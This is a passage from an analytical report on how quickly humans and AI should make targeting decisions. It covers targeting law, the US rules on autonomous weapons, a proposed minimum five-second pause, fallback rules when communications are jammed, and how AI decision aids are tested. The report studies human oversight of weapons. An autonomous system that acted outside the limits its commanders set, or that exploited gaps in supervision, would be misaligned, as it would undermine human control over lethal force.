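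The word "feasible" leaves some room to consider time. When a target appears suddenly, Quéguiner accepts that a force may have to use a faster procedure with criteria prepared in advance, if it still allows practical precautions. Luban notes that the treaty never specifies how much danger soldiers must accept. "Feasible" can't mean everything technically possible, or no attack could begin, but it also can't exclude every check that adds the slightest risk. Some governments wanted the word to cover anything relevant to military success, which the Red Cross considers too broad in its commentary.

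The US Defense Department revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) reports that American forces must now presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The update also affirms that commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" if they assess the available information in good faith. The good-faith condition matters because a commander who ignores a warning about outdated intelligence is no longer relying on all the available information.

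So the law permits a headquarters to consider how long a check would take, but not to let a calculation override these duties. Under the model, a force losing 0.4 lives a minute should act at once, even with a 10 percent chance of killing ten people by mistake. Under the law, the commander must first have good reason to believe that the target is military, and must consider whether a feasible check could confirm it. If the commander only suspects that it is, the lives that delay might lose can't make the strike lawful. The force has to find out more or protect its troops in some other way.

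The law also limits what a commander may count as a benefit. If an enemy mortar is firing from the courtyard of an apartment building, Luban says the commander must weigh the civilians in the building against the advantage of destroying that mortar. The commander may not count the value of winning the whole war, or a government's wish to avoid casualties because they would be unpopular at home. Protecting soldiers does count, because it is a military advantage.

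Luban argues that the proportionality rule also sets an upper limit of one additional civilian death for each soldier's life saved. This is an interpretation, since the treaty gives no number. The statute of the International Criminal Court is more lenient, making an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. Luban warns against using that standard to decide how to fight, since a criminal law may deliberately give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

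A headquarters that uses a waiting-time model should therefore apply the legal rules first and compare only the options they allow. It also has to keep watching the target after the calculated time has passed. If an officer approves a strike after 4.2 minutes and someone sees children near the target a minute later, the force may have to call it off, or stop partway, as the helicopter crew did in Uruzgan.

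## Who should decide, and when may a machine act first?

The best person to decide is usually whoever knows most about the target and can still answer within the decision window. Sometimes nobody can answer in time. An anti-tank rocket, for example, arrives before a crew could discuss it, so people have to decide in advance what a machine may shoot at.

### Five ways to share the authority

| Arrangement | Delay it removes | Error it lets through | Who answers for the result |
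|---|---|---|---|
| Central approval: a headquarters approves each strike | None | Late answers, and decisions by people who can't see the fight | The approving officer |
| Delegation: the unit on the spot decides | The wait for a distant officer | Mistakes about things the unit can't see, such as a neighboring patrol | The unit's commander, and the superior who delegated |
| Advance conditions: a unit may fire if listed conditions hold | Most deliberation during the fight | Cases nobody foresaw | Whoever set the conditions, and whoever judged that they held |
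| Human on the loop: the system acts unless a supervisor stops it | The wait for approval | Mistakes the supervisor misses or notices too late | The commander who put the system to use, and the supervisor if there was a real chance to stop it |
| Automatic defense: a machine fires at incoming projectiles | All human decision time once someone switches it on | Friendly or harmless objects that resemble projectiles | The commander who switched it on, and the officials who approved it |

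The last column gives the most natural answer in a normal chain of command, though an inquiry might spread the blame more widely.

Central approval is worth the delay when headquarters has information the unit lacks. At Ganjgal, staff in the operations center knew less than the people they overruled, so delegating the decision would probably have worked better. But the pilots who shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994 were at the scene and lacked information, available elsewhere, that would have stopped them.

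Commanders can set the conditions for firing before a battle, when they are under less pressure. A headquarters might let a battalion fire on any mortar that has shelled it in the last two minutes, as long as no house stands within 300 meters. This goes further than planning targets in advance, as the column at Ganjgal had done, because the battalion does not need approval each time it fires.

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each strike, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a supervisor stops it. The second arrangement avoids delay when the supervisor is busy, but the supervisor may not see every strike. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them mistaken, and a supervisor recognizes 80 percent of the mistakes they look at. If the supervisor must approve every strike, 10 mistaken ones go ahead. If the supervisor is on the loop and has time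 to look at only half of the strikes, 30 mistaken ones go ahead. The supervisor never saw 25 of those 30, so it would be unfair to treat their failure to stop them as a decision to allow them.

People still have to decide when to switch on an automatic defense, and they can decide too late. The automatic gun on USS Stark was still on standby when the missiles hit.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

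The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is one the military intends to use only against targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. Because the definition depends on intended use, the same drone could be semi-autonomous in one role and autonomous in another. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

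Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notification of these waivers.

Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review, provided they target equipment and not people. The 2023 text extends this exemption to systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This extension is harder to justify because a delay mainly endangers a machine, although soldiers may depend on it.

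The directive covers only weapons, so software such as Maven that recommends targets to people presumably falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revised policy should treat AI software as a weapon system in its own right if it selects targets and decides when to strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about autonomous weapons.

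The policy is under revision. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary until September 3 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No updated text appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth has proposed such a command and that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it.

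Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, read the June memorandum as placing accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the sentence that makes commanders accountable is about civil liberties and surveillance, so it does little to clarify who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The requirement followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

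The same article describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's approval did not make the bill law, and as the article describes it, the bill sets no minimum time for human review.

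### A minimum of five seconds

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, would require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack.

Five seconds lies between two bounds. The lower bound comes from studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. According to Viteznik, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and they keep gaining understanding until about seven. The upper bound comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

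The upper bound is less relevant than it looks because that research was about information that arrived late, not time spent thinking. If the display keeps updating while the officer pauses, the officer's information need not get older.

The proposed pause would not apply to systems that shoot at incoming munitions. Trophy and Iron Fist, for example, protect vehicles by destroying rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Other systems intercept artillery and mortar shells within seconds of detecting them. Commanders could also waive the pause for operational reasons, or require a longer one where many civilians live or the target is ambiguous.

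The exclusion works only if the machine can tell a munition from an aircraft. When a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003, their computer had classified it as an incoming missile, so the exclusion would have removed the pause in a case that needed one. Even with a pause, the crew would probably still have fired. Viteznik puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Viteznik accepts that the case doesn't prove a five-second pause would have prevented the deaths.

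### Would an enemy without the pause gain an advantage?

Viteznik concedes that pausing for a human decision would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed. An expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* called the wait for a human to look at a picture and press "fire" "an eternity at machine speed". The expert worked on a simulation by the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which soldiers commanded swarms of robots and constantly wanted to interrupt them. The article gives no figures for the effect of the interruptions, and the simulated world was far simpler than a battlefield.

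A five-second pause does more harm when opportunities are short. If opportunities last ten minutes on average and can end at any moment, less than 1 percent of them will end during the pause. If they last ten seconds on average, 39 percent will. Troops who suffer 0.3 casualties a minute would suffer, on average, one more casualty for every 40 such pauses.

The objection is strong when two drones detect each other at the same moment, but weak for most strikes on buildings or vehicles. Waiving human review for combat between uncrewed machines far from any people would sacrifice little, because few lives would depend on that review.

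Viteznik replies that American forces already operate with delays, and that the US Navy's Aegis ship defense system and the Patriot missile system give supervisors a window in the "low single-digit seconds" to intervene. This helps show that supervision and speed can coexist, but a five-second rule could still lengthen some of those windows unless an exclusion or waiver applied.

### Is five seconds enough for judgment?

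Five seconds is usually too short for human judgment, if judgment means checking the evidence, because an officer generally needs longer than a driver to take in the situation. The 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described for the Lavender targeting system were four times as long as a five-second minimum would require. Under that minimum, one person could approve 720 targets an hour.

The pause also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time to examine the target. If a system recommends ten strikes at once, all ten five-second pauses run at the same time, so a single officer has an average of half a second to review each strike.

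Viteznik calls the figure a floor and expects services to build longer requirements on it. It would rule out instant attacks on people and vehicles in ordinary cases. It would help least under the greatest time pressure, when commanders would use the waivers. In slower cases, a force can usually wait far longer than five seconds. A separate rule would still have to settle whether the system may fire if nobody has answered when the pause ends.

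### Command instead of control

A pause before each attack keeps a person closely involved in it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should instead exercise authority earlier and more broadly. According to the paper, "meaningful human control", a popular standard for the responsible use of military AI, assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. The paper argues that as machines become more capable, commanding them makes more sense than controlling them.

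Hepworth and colleagues use mission command as their model. It dates back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's official philosophy of command. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and describes the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. The commander is therefore accountable for the result even without having approved every step.

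In the valley, a commander might order a group of armed drones to keep attackers from reaching the battalion until noon, without firing near houses. The drones would not need approval for each target, which would save time and let them keep operating if the radio failed. The danger is in situations the order does not cover. If an allied patrol came down the slope, a sergeant would realize that the order did not apply to it, but a drone would need to recognize the patrol or have a rule that covered it.

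Hepworth and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty, marking several principles of mission command as both "yes" and "no" for machines, depending on the context. Mission command also relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, which soldiers build by training together. Using mission command with machines is persuasive for tasks whose limits a commander can state fully, such as searching an area, but much less so for deciding whether a person is an enemy, which depends heavily on details that no order can list.

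### A simulation of changing authority

A commander could also give an AI more authority when things go well and take it back when they don't. Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated this in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, with a person and an AI jointly assessing whether an attack is proportionate. In the scenario, a cyberattack would disable a coastal city's air defenses for an hour to let aircraft through. It might also cut off hospital data links and the control of shipping.

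The AI's authority, *U*, changes at the rate

0.45 × *T* + 0.35 × *S* − 0.25 × *σ*

where *T* is the person's trust in the AI, *S* is their shared situation awareness and *σ* is the uncertainty of the environment. The simulation begins with *T* at 0.40, *S* at 0.25 and *σ* at 0.35. The last two terms then cancel out, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18.

During the first half hour, the person and the AI learned from each other and authority rose gradually. Then trust collapsed, and the model abruptly withdrew authority. The proportionality score was positive for only 44 percent of the hour, which Maathuis and Cools treat as a reason to delay, cancel or replan the attack.

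The formula helps explain why the withdrawal came so late. If uncertainty stays at 0.35 and shared awareness drops to zero, authority still rises until trust has fallen below about 0.19, less than half its starting value. A designer could give uncertainty more weight to make authority fall sooner. A sudden withdrawal is risky because it returns the work to a person just when the situation has become confusing.

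The 44 percent figure is weak evidence about real attacks because Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and weights, and no people took part. The model also makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so taking authority away automatically lowers the score. In law, the advantage of disabling an air defense network depends on what that achieves, not on who made the decision. As printed, the workload equation also contains a term that makes the person's workload grow faster as the AI takes over more, although the paper describes that term as relief from work.

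### When communications fail

If an enemy jams the radio link or hills block it, a machine that needs permission cannot act, as the expert in Breaking Defense pointed out. A weak link may not be enough either, because a person needs at least a clear picture of the target, and often video, to make an informed decision.

A fallback rule determines what a system does when no human answer arrives in time. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, set one for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If these weapons lost communications, they were not to select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected.

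The 2023 version has no such sentence. It requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator, and without a communications link it can only end the attack. This protects against a weapon that goes outside its limits, but an autonomous weapon that loses contact while inside them may continue. The change may matter less for semi-autonomous weapons, since their definition still requires an operator to select the targets.

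Communication failures harm some tasks more than others. Southern (2010), in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, simulated a team of uncrewed vehicles with different networks and message delays. A computer model stood in for the operator, and its results matched those of an earlier experiment with people. The team still searched the area and found targets well under poor communications, but it got worse at tracking targets and destroying hostile ones as delays grew, especially in poorly connected networks. Southern found no evidence that having the operator replan more often made up for this.

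That pattern suggests separate fallback rules for separate tasks. A drone that loses contact can keep searching, because its search performance drops little and a mistake wastes only fuel. Firing calls for more caution, because performance drops more and nobody can undo a strike.

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting does great harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A mistake is easy to reverse** | Continue under old orders: a drone keeps searching | Act within broad limits: a drone moves to a better position to restore the link |
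| **A mistake is irreversible** | Hold: a drone doesn't strike a building | Act within narrow limits set in advance: a gun shoots down shells aimed at a base |

The longer a drone is out of contact with headquarters, the more dangerous it becomes to keep following old orders. If a headquarters changes a certain kind of order once every two hours on average, there is a 39 percent chance that it will have done so within an hour of losing contact. A drone with an excellent view of a slope may still have no information that the patrol there is friendly or that a ceasefire has begun. An order to fire therefore needs an expiry time, after which the drone goes back to holding fire.

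Holding fire can also kill, for example when troops are waiting for artillery support. By the waiting-time comparison, holding fire is worthwhile if fewer lives would be lost during the expected outage than renewed contact would save. But nobody may know how long the outage will last, and an enemy can prolong it at will by jamming. If waiting would do great harm, a commander might instead let a system attack only weapons that are firing, within a marked area and for a limited time. An auction like the one Ullah and colleagues simulated could divide the work between the systems without a central commander, but people would still have to set those limits beforehand.

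An enemy who learns the fallback rule can exploit it. Jamming disables a drone that holds fire when it loses contact, and it prevents the supervisor from stopping a drone that continues. In a letter about the directive's revision, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. If a jammed drone stops selecting new targets, jamming is less useful for causing such incidents but more useful for protecting the enemy's troops.

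## Which designs save time without dropping the check, and how can they be tested?

The safest way to save time is to shorten the wait before and after a check without changing the check itself. An officer who needs seven minutes to review a request will catch the same mistakes whether the request waited ten seconds or an hour. Software can shorten the review too, but then someone has to show that the reviewer still catches mistakes.

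Researchers have tested few of these designs directly.

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Sort requests by urgency and reversibility | Calculation only |
| Settle routine questions before the operation | Real cases, some good and some bad, but no controlled experiment |
| Start reversible steps during the review | Proposal only |
| Review in parallel | Calculation for people; one run with three AI agents |
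| Keep a shared record of who has confirmed what | Related experiments on team summaries and AI agents, both very small |
| Display the age and source of data | A NASA prototype that users liked, with no measured effect on decisions |
| Show fewer and better options | Proposal only |
| Match the depth of AI interaction to the time available | Proposal only for people; tests of fast and slow models without people |

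### Shortening the queue

Suppose an artillery desk receives 8 requests an hour and one officer needs 7 minutes for each, so an answer takes 105 minutes on average. A quarter of the requests are urgent. If the officer always takes a waiting urgent request next, and still spends 7 minutes on each request, the average answer time falls to about 16 minutes for urgent requests and rises to about 135 for the others.

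This stops working when units learn that "urgent" gets a faster answer. If they mark three quarters of their requests urgent, those take 29 minutes on average and the rest more than five and a half hours. If they mark everything urgent, the average is 105 minutes again. Someone outside the requesting unit could assign the priority, but that person may not know how bad the situation is.

Sorting requests by reversibility can save even more time, because the officer no longer has to review all of them. A sergeant could approve moving a surveillance drone, since the drone can fly back. If a quarter of the requests are like this, the officer receives 6 an hour instead of 8, and the average answer takes 23 minutes. But some steps are harder to reverse than they look. If the drone was watching over another patrol, that patrol could walk into an ambush before the drone returns.

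Staff can also settle routine questions before the operation, such as where the neighboring unit's boundary runs and which buildings are on the no-strike list. As Ganjgal showed, this saves little time if headquarters can still refuse each request. The answers need an expiry time, because people may have moved into a building that was empty during planning.

CSET similarly recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and in what context their staff may use a decision support system, and prepare to change its settings as conditions change. For example, a headquarters might let software propose targets in open desert but not in a town. The staff would then not have to argue about whether to use the software during a fight.

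Faster planning could leave more time for this preparation. US Army commanders follow a rule of thumb that gives a headquarters one third of the time before an operation and its subordinates two thirds (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*). If an operation is 12 hours away, the headquarters gets four hours. If AI cuts its planning to one hour, the subordinates gain three hours to plan targets and rehearse, provided the headquarters doesn't use that time to refine the plan.

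### Working while the review continues

Some preparation for a strike is reversible, so it can begin before anyone approves the strike. The battalion in the valley could hold for ten minutes, and its guns needed two. Suppose aiming the guns and preparing the shells takes 90 seconds of that. If the gun crew does this during the review, the headquarters has nine and a half minutes to decide instead of eight. An aircraft could likewise fly toward a fight while officers discuss whether it may attack.

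Early preparation ties up guns and aircraft that others may need. The gunship near Ganjgal was supporting another operation, so even moving it closer would have left the troops in that operation with less protection. Once the guns are aimed and the crew is waiting, an officer may also find it harder to say no, and the crew may take silence for consent. The system should therefore block the final step until someone has recorded an approval.

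Parallel review saves time when both reviewers are free but can add delay when they are busy. Suppose two officers must approve each of the 8 requests an hour, and each officer takes 7 minutes on average to review one. If the first officer refuses 30 percent and passes on the rest, an approved request takes about 125 minutes, including waiting. If both officers receive every request at the same time, it takes about 145 minutes, because the second officer now also reviews requests that the first would have stopped. A shared list that removes a request from both desks as soon as either officer refuses it would recover some of that time.

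### Showing what has been checked

An officer who can't see which checks are complete has to ask, and may repeat a call that a colleague made five minutes ago. A shared record would have one line for each check. For example, a line might show that a named sergeant radioed the neighboring unit at 6:02 and confirmed that no friendly troops were within 600 meters. A blank line would show the officer whom to call next.

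The record must include the source of each confirmation. When McLaughlin's team checked the mosque in Iraq, a list of completed checks would have looked reassuring, but a column for sources could have shown that several checks relied on the same old picture. Keeping the record current also takes time, and a busy officer may trust a tick without reading the details.

Madison and colleagues suggest new staff roles for this work, including checking incoming data for enemy deception. They also cite an experiment on scheduling teams, in which people and AI performed best when one person mediated between them. The mediator could correct for events the AI had not predicted. But a mediator adds a handover, so a headquarters would have to test whether the better decisions justify the delay.

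The age of the data matters as much as its source. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to ask how a system's data was collected and how often it is updated. A useful display would show the date of the last observation separately from the date of the last change to the record. Otherwise, a record can look new because a clerk corrected the spelling of a building's name, even though nobody has observed the building again.

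Displaying a warning may not be enough. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. A stronger design would hold the strike until someone obtained a new image or gave a written reason for going ahead. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of that war. If 300 of those targets had carried warnings that each took five minutes to check, five people could have checked them all in five hours. They could have done much of that work before the war began. The same rule would be dangerous for troops under fire, who might need an answer before any new image arrived.

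### Fitting the AI's help to the time available

Software can reduce how much people have to read by showing only a few options. If it shows three, each with a 70 percent chance of being valid, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are invalid is 2.7 percent. But the mistakes are often related. If the software has recorded an allied patrol in the wrong valley, all three plans may direct shells at the patrol's actual position.

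The few options should therefore be based on different interpretations of the situation. One could assume that the figures on the slope are the enemy, and another that they might be the patrol. This would also make Talbert's "triage trap" less likely, since the officer would see at least one explanation that the software rated as less probable.

Madison and colleagues propose that software adjust several things to the time available: how many options it shows, how many simulations it runs on each, and what it asks of people. With plenty of time, it could ask for detailed criticism. With little, it could ask the officer to pick from a short list. It could also favor plans with predictable outcomes over plans that might succeed brilliantly or fail badly. One version might look like this:

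| Time available | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | Simulates many plans and revises them after each round of comments | Set limits, criticize and rewrite |
| One hour | Simulates a handful and shows three that differ | Compare them and correct one |
| Five minutes | Shows one or two predictable options and the age of the evidence | Check the target against a separate source, then choose |
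| Ten seconds | Follows conditions that a commander set in advance | Stop it if something looks wrong |

Nobody has tested such a system in a headquarters. Madison and colleagues found that existing methods for trading speed against accuracy worked only in much simpler settings, often without any people involved. They expected small applications within about five years and more advanced systems by 2040. The software has developed quickly since then, and the tools in the DASH experiments already write plans in under a minute. How to divide the remaining minutes between the software and the people is still largely unresolved.

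The main danger is a false deadline. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado thought they had about a minute. A system that relied on this estimate would have asked as few questions as possible, when one more might have saved two lives. So the display should show what the deadline is based on, and the software should not readily drop a check because of a single sensor's classification.

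Missing staff create a similar problem. Madison and colleagues want software to keep working if suddenly only two people are available and some expertise is missing. That is sensible for drafting a plan, but if the legal adviser is absent, the software should show that nobody has done the legal review instead of quietly producing its own.

### What to measure

A test of any of these designs should record when the first usable report arrives, when each person receives, opens and passes on the request, and when the order reaches the unit. Without the opening time, evaluators can't tell a slow reviewer from an unread request. If a decision takes 20 minutes but people work on it for only 6, software that halves the working time saves 3 minutes, while better alerts might save more by shortening the 14 minutes of waiting.

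Timestamps don't show when a person understood the problem, as Cummings and Mitchell found with their drone operators. Testers could pause an exercise at random moments and ask the officer, for example, where the friendly troops are. They would have to subtract the pauses from the decision times and pause only occasionally, because each question also reminds the officer to look.

The most useful single result is the share of decisions that people make inside the decision window. An average can hide it. Suppose the window is 5 minutes. A team that always takes 4.5 minutes never misses it. Another team takes 2 minutes in 85 percent of cases and 9 minutes in the rest. Its average is

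0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 9 = 3.05 minutes

The second team is almost a minute and a half faster on average, but it misses the window 15 percent of the time. Its median time of 2 minutes makes it look even better.

Average decision times also leave out requests that nobody answers, so a headquarters could ignore its ten hardest requests and still report an excellent average. Testers should count an unanswered request as a miss, unless the staff deliberately chose to do nothing.

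Testers have to measure speed and errors in the same trials. If a team decides in time in 95 percent of trials and correctly in 95 percent, the share in which it does both could be anywhere from 90 to 95 percent. A team might also make most of its errors in its fast trials, which separate tests of speed and accuracy would not reveal. Testers should report wrong strikes separately from valid strikes that the team refused, since a reviewer can eliminate wrong strikes by refusing everything.

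### How many trials are enough?

Serious errors may be rare, and a short test can easily miss them. Suppose a system goes through 300 trials without one. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even after 300 trials without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, like the one against Iran, a 1 percent rate would mean 130 serious errors. In general, the upper limit after *n* error-free trials is about 3/*n*, so testers would need about 3,000 such trials to bring it down to 0.1 percent.

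This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real operation. Running the same ten scenarios 30 times each mostly tests those ten situations. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in aerial images. If it was trained on pictures of Houston, it might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A targeting system could fail in the same way when a war moves from desert to city, even if it has passed many desert trials.

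Simulations make it practical to run thousands of trials, but the simulation may be wrong. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few military models of tactics and operations had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A simulation can predict where a shell will land far more reliably than what an ambusher will do next.

### Making the test hard enough

A system that works with a rested staff and a clear radio may fail in an ambush, so testers need to create the conditions that cause trouble. They can start with overload. At 4 requests an hour, the officer who needs 7 minutes for each would take an average of 13 minutes to answer, including the wait. At 8 an hour, the average would be 105 minutes. A test at half the expected load would therefore greatly underestimate the real delay. Testers should raise the load until decisions start to miss the window,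 and then repeat the exercise with key people absent, as they were at Ganjgal.

Testers have to plant wrong advice to find out whether reviewers catch it. They might label a school as a barracks in the database and see whether reviewers look at the recent image. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. If they catch 240 of 300, the range narrows to about 75 to 84 percent.

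Planting that many errors also distorts the test, because reviewers who see a mistake every few minutes will stay alert. In war, perhaps one recommendation in 500 is wrong, and a test with 20 errors at that rate would need 10,000 recommendations. A reasonable compromise is to measure the catch rate in sessions with many errors, then run a few long, dull sessions with only one or two. If reviewers miss most of the errors in the dull sessions, the first catch rate overstates how many they would catch in war.

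Testers should also cut the communications link before and after approval to check whether the fallback rule works. They should test reconnection separately, because a burst of delayed messages could overwrite newer information, as late corrections did in *StreamDecisionBench*.

Tests can show what the AI adds only if the same staff also work without it. Half the teams should start with the AI and half without, so that practice doesn't inflate the AI's results, as it may have in the first DASH round. A third condition should give people a shared map and record without AI, because a better display may account for much of the gain. Testing the AI alone is also worthwhile, since Baker and colleagues' results suggest that human review doesn't always improve accuracy.

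To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10 to 5 percent, testers making these comparisons would need roughly 430 independent trials in each condition. Each round of an experiment like DASH is much too short for that, so they would have to combine results from several rounds or accept that they could detect only large differences.

### What US rules require as evidence

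The main American rules on this kind of testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These tests check whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. The manual supplements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the procedures for operational tests in general.

The manual requires much of the right evidence. Every program needs a strategy for evaluating the human and the machine as a team. Testers must assess accuracy, response time, workload, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. They must withhold some test data from the developers, and those data should allow for false or erroneous inputs. Programs must also plan how to monitor a system after the military fields it and define what would trigger a new test.

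The manual does not call for a test without AI for comparison, or set a limit on decision time. "Response time" in the manual means how quickly the system responds to a user or another input, so a tool could score well on this measure while its recommendations sit unread for an hour. The manual refers testers to other documents for further measures, so a program may measure more, but the manual does not require it to report the share of decisions made in time.

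The manual, as issued in December 2024, also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning because procedures for testing them were not mature. This is a large gap, since the manual would not cover a tool that uses a language model to write courses of action. Probasco and colleagues warn that such tools are especially hard to test because users can ask them for almost anything, including tasks nobody has checked.

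Guidebooks offer more detail but don't bind anyone in the same way. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, says that instructions and manuals state what programs must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing while a system is still in development. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that technical measures of a system may not track its performance in operations, so good results during development may not carry over.

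In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how the rules would apply to an imaginary program whose software combined imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They followed it through the planning phase of the Pentagon's standard process for buying software, alongside an ordinary program that plans flight routes. The rules worked well enough for the route planner. For the targeting software, they explicitly supported testing, as long as the program office found the right supplementary guidance, but only partially supported human oversight.

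The Pentagon has principles on accountability and human control, but Lugo and Davis found no required oversight plan and no review that a program must pass before development begins. A program could therefore reach the field without documented limits on its use or a technical means for people to override it. Only one of the two researchers did the rating, and the study reflects policies as of November 2025. Their list of governing documents also omits Manual 5000.101, whose team evaluation strategy fills some of the gap. That strategy evaluates oversight in testing but does not require programs to design it in from the start.

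Lugo and Davis warn that a program office may treat a new model version as an ordinary software update, because the rules set no clear threshold for retesting. Three hundred trials of the old version without a failure are weak evidence about a new one that has learned from different data. CSET recommends certifying units continuously, requiring official qualifications for people who use these systems in lethal operations, and documenting system flaws and user mistakes. These are also proposals, but records of near misses would at least give testers realistic errors to plant in trials.

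According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. In late October 2026, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two thirds, which would make it hard to run thousands of trials for every system and repeat them after each major update.
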